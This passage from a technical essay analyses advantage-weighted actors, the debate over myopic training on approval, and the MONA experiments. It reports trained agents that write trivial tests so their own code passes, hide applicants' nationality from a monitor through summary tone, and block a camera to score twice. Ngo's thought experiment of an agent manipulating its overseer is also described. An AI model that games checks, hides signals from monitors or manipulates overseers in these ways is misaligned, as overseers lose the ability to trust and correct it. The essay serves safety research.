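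Imitation policies became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals when they had trained on more distant ones. Policies trained with a value-based objective declined less, although how much less depended on the objective and network type. The main results cover four robot-arm environments with three training runs each.

Distance alone didn't explain the decline, since policies trained on some distant goals could still perform well, provided that nearby goals were common enough in the training data. Mixing in unrelated states as goals made every method worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at how informative the goal is about the recorded action.

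### A bound on how much the goal can matter

They analyse the same kind of solution that AWR uses, with a goal g added:

π*(a|s, g) ∝ p(a|s, g) exp(Q(s, a, g)/β)

Here p(a|s, g) describes which actions the recordings contain in s when the relabelled goal is g. Let μ(a|s) be the behaviour policy, which ignores the goal. Zhou and colleagues prove that

E[TV(π*, μ)²] ≤ E[Δ²]/(8β²) + I(A; G | S)

The left side measures how much the goal changes the policy. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of actions. On the right, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest Q among the recorded actions for a given state and goal. I(A; G | S), the conditional mutual information, measures how much knowing the goal helps predict the recorded action when the state is already known. Both averages are over the states and goals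 in training.

The proof goes from π* to μ in two steps, with p in between. The triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by KL divergence, give

TV(π*, μ)² ≤ KL(π*‖p) + KL(p‖μ)

Moving from p to π* only reweights the actions by exp(Q/β), so the distribution changes little if Q/β barely varies across actions. This gives the Δ term. The average of the other divergence is exactly the mutual information. Imitation has no Q, so only the mutual information remains.

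Both terms can shrink as goals become more distant. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ is 0.99, and a wrong action delays it by two steps. The right and wrong actions then differ in value by 0.018 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.00013 when it is 500 steps away. With β = 0.05, AWR weights the better action 1.43 times as heavily as the worse one at 10 steps and 1.003 times as heavily at 500. Even with a perfect critic, the actor is almost doing plain imitation when the goal is 500 steps away.

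This part of the problem depends on the scale of the values. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the same mistake lowers the value by 2 at any distance from the goal. Taking the logarithm of the discounted values also makes this difference constant. Park and colleagues used a similar transformation in the actor loss of SAC+BC and found it crucial on long tasks.

The mutual information depends on the recordings, so rescaling can't restore it. Suppose a robot moves three cubes, one at a time and in random order. If the goal is the state after the first move, it shows which cube moved first, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. If the goal is the state after two moves, either moved cube could have been first, so the goal gives only about 0.58 bits. After all three moves, the goal gives no information about which cube moved first.

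Zhou and colleagues show that, with a Markov behaviour policy, a later state can't contain more information about an action than an earlier state does. The information falls when different routes lead to the same state, for instance when a robot makes a mistake and later corrects it.

The bound applies to the ideal policy, averaged over the training goals. It explains why the goal has little influence on π* when both terms are small. But to explain why training a network on distant goals would make it worse at reaching nearby ones, we have to look at the network itself.

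### What changes inside the network

Zhou and colleagues measured the actor's input Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which its output changes as each input changes slightly. They then calculated what share of the total sensitivity came from the goal rather than the current state.

As the training horizon grew, the goal's share of the policy's sensitivity to its inputs fell under both imitation and value-based objectives, at every distance tested, including for nearby goals. Imitation policies lost the most sensitivity to the goal. Training on unrelated goals had a similar effect. The network apparently learned to rely on the current state in general, even where the goal would still have been useful. However, the Jacobian measures only the response to small changes and doesn't estimate mutual information.

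To test whether sensitivity affects performance, they trained a "teacher" policy on nearby subgoals with AWR and used it to train a "student" that receives the final goal. An existing method, SAW, already trains the student to choose similar actions to the teacher, with more weight on subgoals that the critic rates highly. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for differences in how the two policies' actions respond to small changes in the state. They call this Sobolev bootstrapping. The success rates, in percent, include:

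| Environment | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, giant maze | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 46 | 57 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 57 |
| Three cubes | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 3 |
| 9-button puzzle | 9 | 15 |
| 16-button puzzle | 26 | 41 |

Success rose in 13 of the 16 environments, stayed the same in one and fell by one or two points in the other two. Average success rose from about 56% to 64%. The penalty changes only the actor's training, so these gains are evidence of a weakness in the actor. Although the penalty concerns only the state, it also made the student more sensitive to the goal.

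In the original setup the teacher was a smaller network, which might itself have helped. When Zhou and colleagues gave both policies the same architecture, the gains with several cubes remained, but part of the gain in the giant ant maze disappeared. Simply penalising sensitivity to the state helped much less than Sobolev bootstrapping. When the robot had to move one cube while two others acted as distractions, the better of two such penalties raised success from 18% to 24%, while Sobolev bootstrapping reached 74%.

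The remedy is far from complete. The four-cube task remained almost impossible, and the 9-button puzzle reached only 15% with the remedy, compared with 95% for an ordinary goal-conditioned version of IQL. Information about distant goals is only one of several things that can limit an actor.

### Computing credit and representing behaviour

The phrase "long-term credit assignment" is often used for two separate tasks. The first is computing credit, such as working out that moving the red cube now makes it possible to finish the arrangement later. In weighted-regression methods, this credit comes from the critic and the recorded returns, and the actor's loss adds no further information about delayed rewards.

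The actor still has to represent the behaviour that this credit favours. The advantage weights exist only during training, so afterwards the actor's parameters alone have to produce the right first move from the current state and goal, even when the reason for that move is far in the future. Even perfect advantage weights don't guarantee that the network will learn this mapping or apply it correctly in new states.

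The critic can take back some of this work if we keep using it while the agent is running. An imitation policy then only has to propose plausible actions, and the critic chooses among them. Zhou and Levine found that, with enough proposals, this beat every earlier method they tested on 20 of their tasks, though it required much more computation per action. It was less competitive on the other six, where the recordings came from near-expert policies.

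An actor without a critic has to make the far-sighted choice itself. It could do so through learned responses or some form of internal planning, and the weighted loss doesn't determine which.

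## Whether scoring each action by its long-run value changes what is rewarded

Even if we can't tell how a trained actor arrives at a far-sighted choice, we can ask which choices its training rewards. Suppose we train an agent with a discount factor of zero, but score each action as soon as the agent takes it and include long-run consequences in the score. In a 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo argued that the short horizon then mostly makes no difference to safety. Fellow AI safety researchers Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Abram Demski replied, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when the scores are slightly wrong.

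### Turning scores into rewards

Ngo calls the score M(s, a) an approval function and compares two ways of training. In ordinary training, the agent learns from a reward R with a discount factor γ. In the myopic version, γ is zero and M(s, a) is Q*(s, a), the value under R of taking action a and then acting optimally. In both cases the agent does best by choosing the action with the highest Q*. If planning helps the ordinary agent reach high rewards, it also helps the myopic agent work out which action will score highest. Ngo concludes that both kinds of training favour the same behaviour, including any dangerous behaviour.

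The argument also works in reverse. By the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) equals the reward plus γ times the highest Q* in the next state. If we put any score M in place of Q* and solve for the reward, we get

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where the last term is zero if the episode has ended. M is the optimal Q-function of this reward, so every myopic training setup has a far-sighted counterpart with the same optimal policies. Ngo admits that the maximum can be hard to compute, for example when actions are continuous, but expects that we could usually get close.

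We can check the formula in the three-state example, first with the optimal values and then with the values of the coin-tossing policy. "Quit" has a score and a recovered reward of zero throughout.

| Action | Optimal value | Recovered reward | Coin-tossing value | Recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take in s0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| invest in s0 | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | 2.025 | 2.025 − 0.9 × 4.5 = −2.025 |
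| continue in s1 | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.5 |
| continue in s2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the optimal values, the formula returns the original rewards, including 0 for "invest" and 2 for "take". With the coin-tossing values, it returns different rewards, which penalise investing and continuing. The formula assumes that the agent will act optimally later, so it can only account for the low value of "invest" by adding a penalty. A far-sighted agent trained on these altered rewards would still invest, for a return of 2.025 rather than 2.

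To recover the true reward from the coin-tossing values, we have to replace the maximum with the average over the coin-tossing policy's choices, which gives 2.025 − 0.9 × 2.25 = 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the Q-function of a known policy determines the reward except for how the reward is divided among the possible next states. For example, an action whose reward is 4 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the next state, can have the same Q-value as one whose reward is always 2.

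Farquhar, Shah and colleagues later proved two results that fit Ngo's argument. If the approval for an action includes the optimal value of the state it leads to, training with γ = 0 finds an optimal policy. If it instead includes that state's value under some expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. In the example, even with the coin-tossing policy as the expert, the myopic agent gets 8.1, compared with the expert's 2.01.

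### Policies that stay near the data

Ngo's formula concerns optimal policies, but weighted regression produces a policy that stays near the recorded actions. We can adapt the formula by replacing the maximum with a soft maximum,

β log Σₐ′ μ(a′|s′) exp(M(s′, a′)/β)

The solution behind AWR is then the policy that maximizes the recovered reward over the long run, after subtracting β times the policy's divergence from μ at each step. Two papers prove related results for policies that get a bonus for randomness. *IQ-Learn* (2021) shows that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the advantage function its method learns is always the optimal one for some reward.

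So the equivalence still holds, but the reward may differ from the original. With the coin-tossing critic and β = 1, a single AWR update gives the best far-sighted policy for a reward that subtracts 1.41 for investing and 3.88 for continuing in s1. These deductions would disappear only if the critic learned the optimal values of the problem that includes the divergence penalty.

Staying near the data also makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the scores. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when several actions are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to another. A bonus for randomness prevents such jumps, but the policy then earns somewhat less reward. In s0, the coin-tossing critic scores "invest" and "take" almost equally. If we lower its value for "invest" by 0.03, an agent that picks the highest-scoring action switches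 from always investing to always taking. With weighted regression and β = 1, the probability of "invest" falls only from 0.506 to 0.499.

### Feedback the agent can influence

Ngo states that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process. If the agent can temporarily raise its own feedback, ordinary training rewards it for seeking opportunities to do so. With γ = 0, the agent may still learn to tamper with its feedback when an opportunity arises, but training doesn't reward it for seeking one.

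Ngo doubts that this difference matters much in practice. With basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to discover by chance how to modify its training code, so an agent that modified it would probably have already intended to. The priority would then be to prevent that intention from forming. But this argument is weaker when people give the feedback, because an agent can influence them gradually and be rewarded for each small success.

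Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) take the problem more seriously in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, which Ngo co-wrote. They point out that standard algorithms assume a secure reward function and can perform poorly without one. To fix this, they combine approval with a separate procedure for collecting feedback, in which the overseer judges a different action from the one the agent takes.

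### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

Turner objects that the recovered reward can depend on the action and not just on the state. In the three-state example, "take" in s0 and "continue" in s2 both end the episode, but one has a reward of 2 and the other 10. A reward that depends only on the state the agent reaches could not differ between them unless we split the end state into several.

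The distinction matters because the usual worry about far-sighted agents concerns rewards for outcomes. An agent rewarded for a certain state of the world often has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever that state is. These aims are called convergent instrumental subgoals, and pursuing them is often called power-seeking. Turner argues that most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, although most policies don't seek it.

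Turner imagines giving every action a random score. Some reward makes the resulting policy optimal, but that is no reason to expect the policy to seek power. Whether an approval function is dangerous therefore depends on how it is computed, not on whether an equivalent reward exists.

The restriction to states matters less for language models. *From r to Q* (2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions then match one to one. Since each token leads to its own new text, we can rewrite any reward for a token as a reward for the text it produces. But Turner's random scores are still a problem for Ngo's argument here, because a random reward for every possible text doesn't describe a goal that would make power useful.

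### Shah's case for approval

Shah agrees with much of Ngo's essay, including that asking people for approval would be a serious handicap if they could specify rewards correctly, since they would have to predict the results of each action themselves. Shah also agrees that perfect approval could be converted into a perfect reward, and that myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition. But Shah favors approval when feedback is imperfect, because a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to.

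In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but it learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same targets. Shah points out that a person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Similarly, simple rewards often encourage an agent to gain power because power helps with almost any goal, whereas approval encourages this only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

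A small model of the race shows how this fits with Ngo's formula. At each step the boat can finish for a reward of 1 or circle back to the same place for no reward, and γ is 0.99. An overseer gives "finish" a score of 1 and "circle" a score of 0. The formula turns these scores into a reward of 1 for finishing and −0.99 for every circle. The equivalent reward therefore penalises the behaviour that the original designers failed to anticipate. They could have written that penalty only if they had already judged, as the overseer did, that circling was bad. This is the strongest reason to doubt that Ngo's equivalence answers Shah, since it shows that a safe reward exists without showing that anyone would have chosen it.

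Shah also asks why we would convert approval into a reward. The overseer has already done the credit assignment, and the conversion would undo it. In the three-state example, the conversion would turn the 8.1 for "invest" back into 0, and a one-step critic would need three sweeps to recover the 8.1.

### When the errors are the same size

Shah's claim is false if errors are measured only by their size. In the boat model, the exact optimal values are 1 for finishing and 0.99 for circling once and then finishing. If the scores are these values, an error of slightly more than 0.01 in favour of circling makes a myopic agent circle forever. The threshold is the same for a far-sighted agent with an error in the reward for each circle, because a reward of 0.01 per circle has a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the value of finishing.

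The worst-case guarantee is also the same for errors in Q-values and errors in rewards. If every optimal Q-value is wrong by at most δ, the best-scoring action can be worse than the truly best one by at most 2δ. Summing these losses over time with the performance difference identity shows that the agent loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of return. If every reward is wrong by at most δ, the return of any policy is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). The policy that is best under the wrong rewards then loses at most twice that, or 2δ/(1 − γ).

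Q-values are also harder to estimate accurately than rewards. Xu gives the standard result that a reward error of δ can produce an error of up to δ/(1 − γ) in the optimal Q-function. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1. An overseer who judges actions by working out their long-run value under a faulty reward could make the same amplified error.

Shah's argument therefore works only if people's mistakes are less harmful when they judge actions than when they write rewards. This is plausible for two reasons. The overseer doesn't need to give exact values, because a myopic agent will choose the right action as long as it scores highest. Scores of 1 and 0 leave far more room for error than 1 and 0.99. The overseer can also notice after the tenth circle that something has gone wrong, even without having foreseen it. But Ngo replies that an overseer who notices bad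 behaviour can penalise it in ordinary training too.

### What a competitive overseer has to know

Ngo's main answer is that approval is safe only when it requires little of the overseer. Suppose we want an agent to collect berries. A simple reward for berries encourages it to gain power, and so does simply approving whatever the overseer expects to lead to more berries. Shah answers that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo thinks that to train an agent that can find new strategies, an overseer has to predict what each action leads to and judge those outcomes, which amounts to calculating a reward mentally and converting it to a value. Looking at the actual outcomes would be easier and more accurate.

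In one of Ngo's thought experiments, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer scores each paragraph. The agent plans to include pro-AI propaganda in the book. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and is swayed by it. The overseer then gives the opening a higher score, which reinforces the manipulative plan before the agent has written the later paragraphs.

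An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail is safe from this kind of manipulation, but Ngo argues that such an overseer also can't train an agent to do detailed work. Someone supervising the construction of a rocket, for example, has to know months in advance why the agent needs a particular kind of bolt. Ngo thinks it is unlikely that any level of detail is enough for building rockets but not for manipulation, because engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

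Turner is less convinced that such judgements would add up to a dangerous plan. In Turner's example, one agent maximises a reward for Turner having a fun day, while another maximises Turner's approval of each action as a step towards a fun adventure. The first might take over the world to secure its reward. For the second to do so, Turner would have to approve of many steps, each judged on its own. Ngo replies that the judgements aren't independent, since they all depend on the same forecast of where the plan is heading. If the agent can make that forecast look good, all the steps get higher scores.

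By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that their main difference was whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah thinks they often can, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. Shah also expects the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for instance because it consists of a person working with several AI systems. Shah agrees that the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences if the agent were more capable.

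Ngo also notes that the case for ordinary training assumes that agents can trace later rewards back to the actions responsible. If this turned out to be a major bottleneck, myopic training on approval would look more competitive. In Liu and colleagues' work, critics for language agents ranked actions little better than chance when the end of the task was far away, so the bottleneck is real in at least some long tasks. But an overseer might not be able to make these judgements either.

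### Demski's test

Demski agrees with Ngo that we can learn little from the form of the training process. Demski sees no significant difference between running Q-learning and training a myopic learner to imitate a Q-learning agent step by step. Hubinger disagrees about the learner's internal reasoning. Demski also thinks a useful definition of myopic training should capture Shah's claim, so that training counts as myopic only if small errors in its loss are unlikely to produce huge errors in outcomes.

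The answer depends on how errors spread. Demski imagines an overseer that can consult copies of itself, which can consult more copies. Independent mistakes in the answers to different questions would do limited harm, but a mistake about human values that passes from copy to copy could affect many answers, much as an error in one reward affects the values of many earlier states. Demski doesn't know how to define this precisely.

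*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) compares using the same scores step by step with treating them as rewards to add up over time. Its example is an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state, with a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step and provides access to a goal with a large reward. The agent has to start again after reaching the goal, but it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

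If the chance is 1% and the goal is worth 100, the best policy averages about 0.97 per step. The long-run values of the intermediate state and the goal are then about 97 and 99 above that of the ordinary state. An agent that always chooses the action leading to the highest value on average will move on to the goal. But if we treat the same values as rewards and maximise their long-run average, the agent stays in the intermediate state forever, because every step there gives it almost as much as reaching the goal. Its average under the original reward is then −1, the worst possible. Even a much smaller error, raising the reward of the intermediate state from −1 to 1 and changing nothing else, makes staying there optimal.

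Marklund and colleagues also explain how a learned reward could end up containing values. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they often prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. The researchers prove that when each clip shows a single step and both start in the same state, this method learns the value of each state plus a constant. In an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward gave it points for being in a promising position.

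The harm is usually smaller when the scores are advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that choosing the action with the highest exact optimal advantage at each step gives the same optimal policies as treating that advantage as a reward and maximizing its sum over time, at any discount factor. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the last term in Ngo's formula is zero and the recovered reward is the advantage itself. In the three-state example, "invest" scores 0 and "take" scores −6.1, and no later reward can change which is better.

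Knox and colleagues then tested advantages learned from a limited number of simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. The two uses gave different returns in only 75 of 1,080 runs, mainly because of loops. If a loop's total score is even slightly positive, an agent that adds up undiscounted scores will never finish, while an agent that compares actions one state at a time may still leave. They correctly predicted which use would do better in 73 of the 75 cases, based on the best score available in a loop and whether the best policy should end the episode.

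These results are good evidence for using scores one step at a time when the scores already include future value. They are weaker support for Shah's broader claim, because the errors in the grid worlds came from limited data and not from an overseer's misunderstanding of the situation. They also take the scores as given. If a far-sighted critic calculated the scores from a faulty reward, errors may have accumulated before the actor is trained on those scores.

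### The advantage-weighted actor as semi-myopic

Ngo uses "semi-myopia" to mean training with a discount factor of zero in which the overseer waits to see what happened before scoring each action. If an agent sends an email, purely myopic training requires the overseer to judge it immediately. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait to reward the agent until a good reply arrives, and the algorithm must then attribute the reward to the email. In semi-myopic training, the overseer reads the reply and then scores the email directly.

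An actor trained by AWR closely matches this description, except that the evaluator is an algorithm that calculates the score from recorded rewards and a learned critic. IQL's scores depend less directly on outcomes but still come from observed rewards.

Shah initially defended myopic training by saying that overseers could look at the whole trajectory before giving approval. Ngo replied that this gives up the protection Shah wanted. If a series of actions manipulates the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, an overseer who looks back from that state will approve of every action in the series. Ordinary training would reinforce the same actions after a high final reward, so the overseer has just done the credit assignment that the algorithm would have done. Shah answered that rewards also go wrong in other ways, and agreed that if the concern is manipulation over N actions,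 the overseer shouldn't wait that long to evaluate them.

Farquhar and colleagues later took a position close to Ngo's on this point. They consider the result equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning, with no safety benefit, if an overseer plays out the full trajectory, observes the final reward and does the same calculations. A critic trained on the environment's rewards does those calculations automatically.

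In the boat model, suppose the recorded boat circles half the time and a faulty reward pays 0.1 for each circle. With γ = 0.99, a critic trained on this data values circling at 1.18 and finishing at 1. One AWR update with β = 1 raises the probability of circling from 0.50 to only 0.54, because the actor stays close to the data and the critic's estimates are for a boat that soon finishes anyway. If we keep collecting new data and retraining the critic, circling becomes more common and its estimated value rises towards 10. The boat eventually circles forever and never gets the reward of 1 for finishing. An AWR actor can therefore pass Demski's test on a fixed dataset and fail it after many rounds of new data, although its loss has the same form throughout.

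Shah's argument depends on what the overseer adds to the reward, so it doesn't apply to an actor whose weights come only from observed rewards. It could apply in part to a system that uses both observed rewards and an overseer's judgement. In RECAP, for example, human corrections are always labelled positive, which adds a person's judgement about the right action that the robot's reward might never have supplied.

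## Targets learned from outcomes compared with targets judged by an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it matters that the scores come from an overseer rather than from observed rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), scores each action by an overseer's forecast. In one experiment, they replaced the forecast with observed outcomes.

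MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking by removing the incentive for it, even when nobody would notice the hack. It does nothing about single-step hacks. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In a multi-step hack, the high return requires several actions, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient alone. Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect, since an early action can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that no overseer has seen before.

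### An objective one step long

In each state, MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the environment and r_A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the discounted value of future rewards. MONA leaves that out, so an action gets credit for its long-term usefulness only if the overseer expects it to be useful.

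Farquhar and colleagues call these two sources of far-sightedness "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". The first reinforces any strategy that leads to high returns, whether or not anyone understands why it works, while the second reinforces only strategies that make sense to the person giving the reward.

The overseer can decide its approval in many ways, as long as it doesn't use an action's observed consequences. Approval can come from a hand-written formula, a model trained on human preferences, another language model or a long research project, and the agent may explain its action before the overseer judges it. But approval must not include "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". A critic trained on recorded returns produces this kind of reward.

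The rule is somewhat flexible at very short range. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each click, because this seems safe and prevents silly mistakes.

### Which future states the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives, which an agent has over a quantity if it could get a higher score by setting that quantity directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram of a single decision, with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it influences. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that a control incentive is possible in such a diagram exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the score.

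In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action influences the next state, each state influences the one after it, and every state influences a reward that counts toward the objective. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count toward the objective. In the diagram, both depend on the state that the action leads to, so the agent has an incentive to control that state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward.

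A MONA agent's incentive to control the approval is still a problem, because the agent could gain by making a human rater expect good results from a bad action.

The theorem also assumes that no arrow leads from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits and calculates the approval from what happened, that adds such an arrow. The action can then affect the approval through the later states, so the incentive to control those states returns. This happens even if the objective is unchanged and the agent still maximises a score for one action at a time.

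### Writing tests and then code

In the main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The program's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

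With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list. Its program then returned the input unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, it often wrote programs that just returned a constant. Across ten runs of each method, agents with ordinary training earned more measured reward, but those trained with MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

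Suppose, for example, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training scores the thorough tests at 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial tests at 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while MONA scores both at 0.1.

So MONA did not reward thorough tests either. The agent probably wrote varied tests because the original language model already tended to, and MONA gave it no incentive to stop. This is a benefit, but it depends on the original model already behaving well.

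### Loan decisions with a monitored summary

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then saw only the summary when deciding whether to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

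Ordinary training raised the score well above 0.4, but the monitor found almost nothing. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One pair of applications differed only in whether the applicant was Welsh or English. Both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary for the Welsh applicant described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for the English applicant warned that very little disposable income remained.

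To confirm that nationality was affecting the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The researchers ran each method five times.

The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still used tone rather than stating nationality openly. The researchers suspect that the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so training found the hidden signal first. The experiment therefore shows that long-horizon training can produce hidden signals, but not that a monitor's penalties cause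 them.

### Blocking a camera and scoring twice

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place in a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends if it detects a box going in. But the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box it pushes in, so it can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

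Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the calculated values of a policy that was optimal under the intended reward, which gives +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They then varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but it was more likely to block the camera with longer horizons.

They also ran the comparison with PPO, averaging over ten runs. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the released data:

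| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA succeeded only because its agent never discovered the hack by starting PPO from a policy that always hacked. MONA trained the hack away in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, so it changed what training reinforced as well as what the agent explored.

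All three environments were designed to make hacking profitable and easy to find. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this several times but never settled on it, and ended up bidding as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training setup. Training over a long horizon can therefore fail to find a hack reliably, even when the hack would be rewarded.

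### When approval comes from what happened next

The most relevant test for weighted regression changed only the source of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained with a horizon of one step and was not rewarded for any later action of its own.

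The hack came back. The agent again expressed nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to the tone without having been trained to decode it. Changing an applicant's nationality again lowered the score, confirming that nationality affected the decisions.

Suppose the frozen model follows the tone of the summary 90% of the time. If the agent matches the tone to nationality, the average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest summary can earn at most 0.4. An agent that optimises only the score of its summary will therefore learn to use tone, even if it gives no weight to the future.

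Using a frozen model removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, since training never updated the decision-maker. But the agent could still benefit from influencing the frozen model.

One well-chosen summary can exploit an untrained decision-maker, so the hack in the main loan experiment might not have needed two coordinated steps. To test this, the researchers had a frozen model make the decisions at different points in ordinary training and measured how much reward was lost. Early in training the loss was small, so the agent was mostly exploiting how the original model already reacted. Later the loss grew, which means the agent had learned a multi-step hack in which it wrote and read summaries in a coordinated way.

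Completing a task with a frozen policy and recording the reward gives a sample of Q(s, a) for that policy. A critic trained on recorded returns estimates Q(s, a) for the behaviour policy. The loan experiment therefore resembles advantage-weighted training in that both use a score that already includes later consequences to train an actor that treats each action separately. However, the experiment used policy gradients and fresh attempts, while AWR copies recorded actions.

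### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible approval methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | How a hack could still get a high score |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer completed the task | The overseer makes a mistake in the forecast |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does | The overseer makes a mistake in the forecast |
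| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor expects the hack to succeed but doesn't explain that it is a hack |
| Completes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the reward | The agent's action leads the overseer to complete the hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulator | The hack also works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent complete the task in reality and does the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Any hack that ordinary training would find |

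The first method is very restrictive because the overseer has to be able to finish the task. The second is often more practical, since judging a plan is easier than inventing one and carrying it out. The paper classifies the approval in its main experiments as this second type. The frozen-model experiment uses the fourth method, with the frozen model as the overseer.

If an overseer relies on a prediction market to judge an agent's work, accurate forecasts can teach the agent to hack its reward. Traders might notice that a loan summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward, but they have no reason to tell the overseer how the agent will earn it. The overseer then approves the summary, and the agent learns the hack without anyone observing the real outcome.

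In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues listed prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval. But about three months later, they said a human overseer must not rate outcomes predicted by a highly accurate simulator of the future, such as a prediction market, because this would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacking.

This makes the rule about observed consequences incomplete. A perfect simulator can score an action before the agent takes it, so the score is outcome-independent in the first section's sense. But it equals the score we would get by waiting for the outcome, so it trains the same behaviour. Requiring the overseer to understand and endorse the route to a good result is what protects against the hack.

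An accurate forecast can be safe, however. In Camera Dropbox, an algorithm with complete knowledge of the grid calculated the exact values used for approval. The approval was safe because those values used the intended reward, which subtracts 1 for a second box. If the algorithm had used the reward the agent received, it would have given high approval to blocking the camera. In most real tasks, nobody can write down the intended reward, so the researchers' method relies on an overseer's judgement instead.

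### Approval from a learned model

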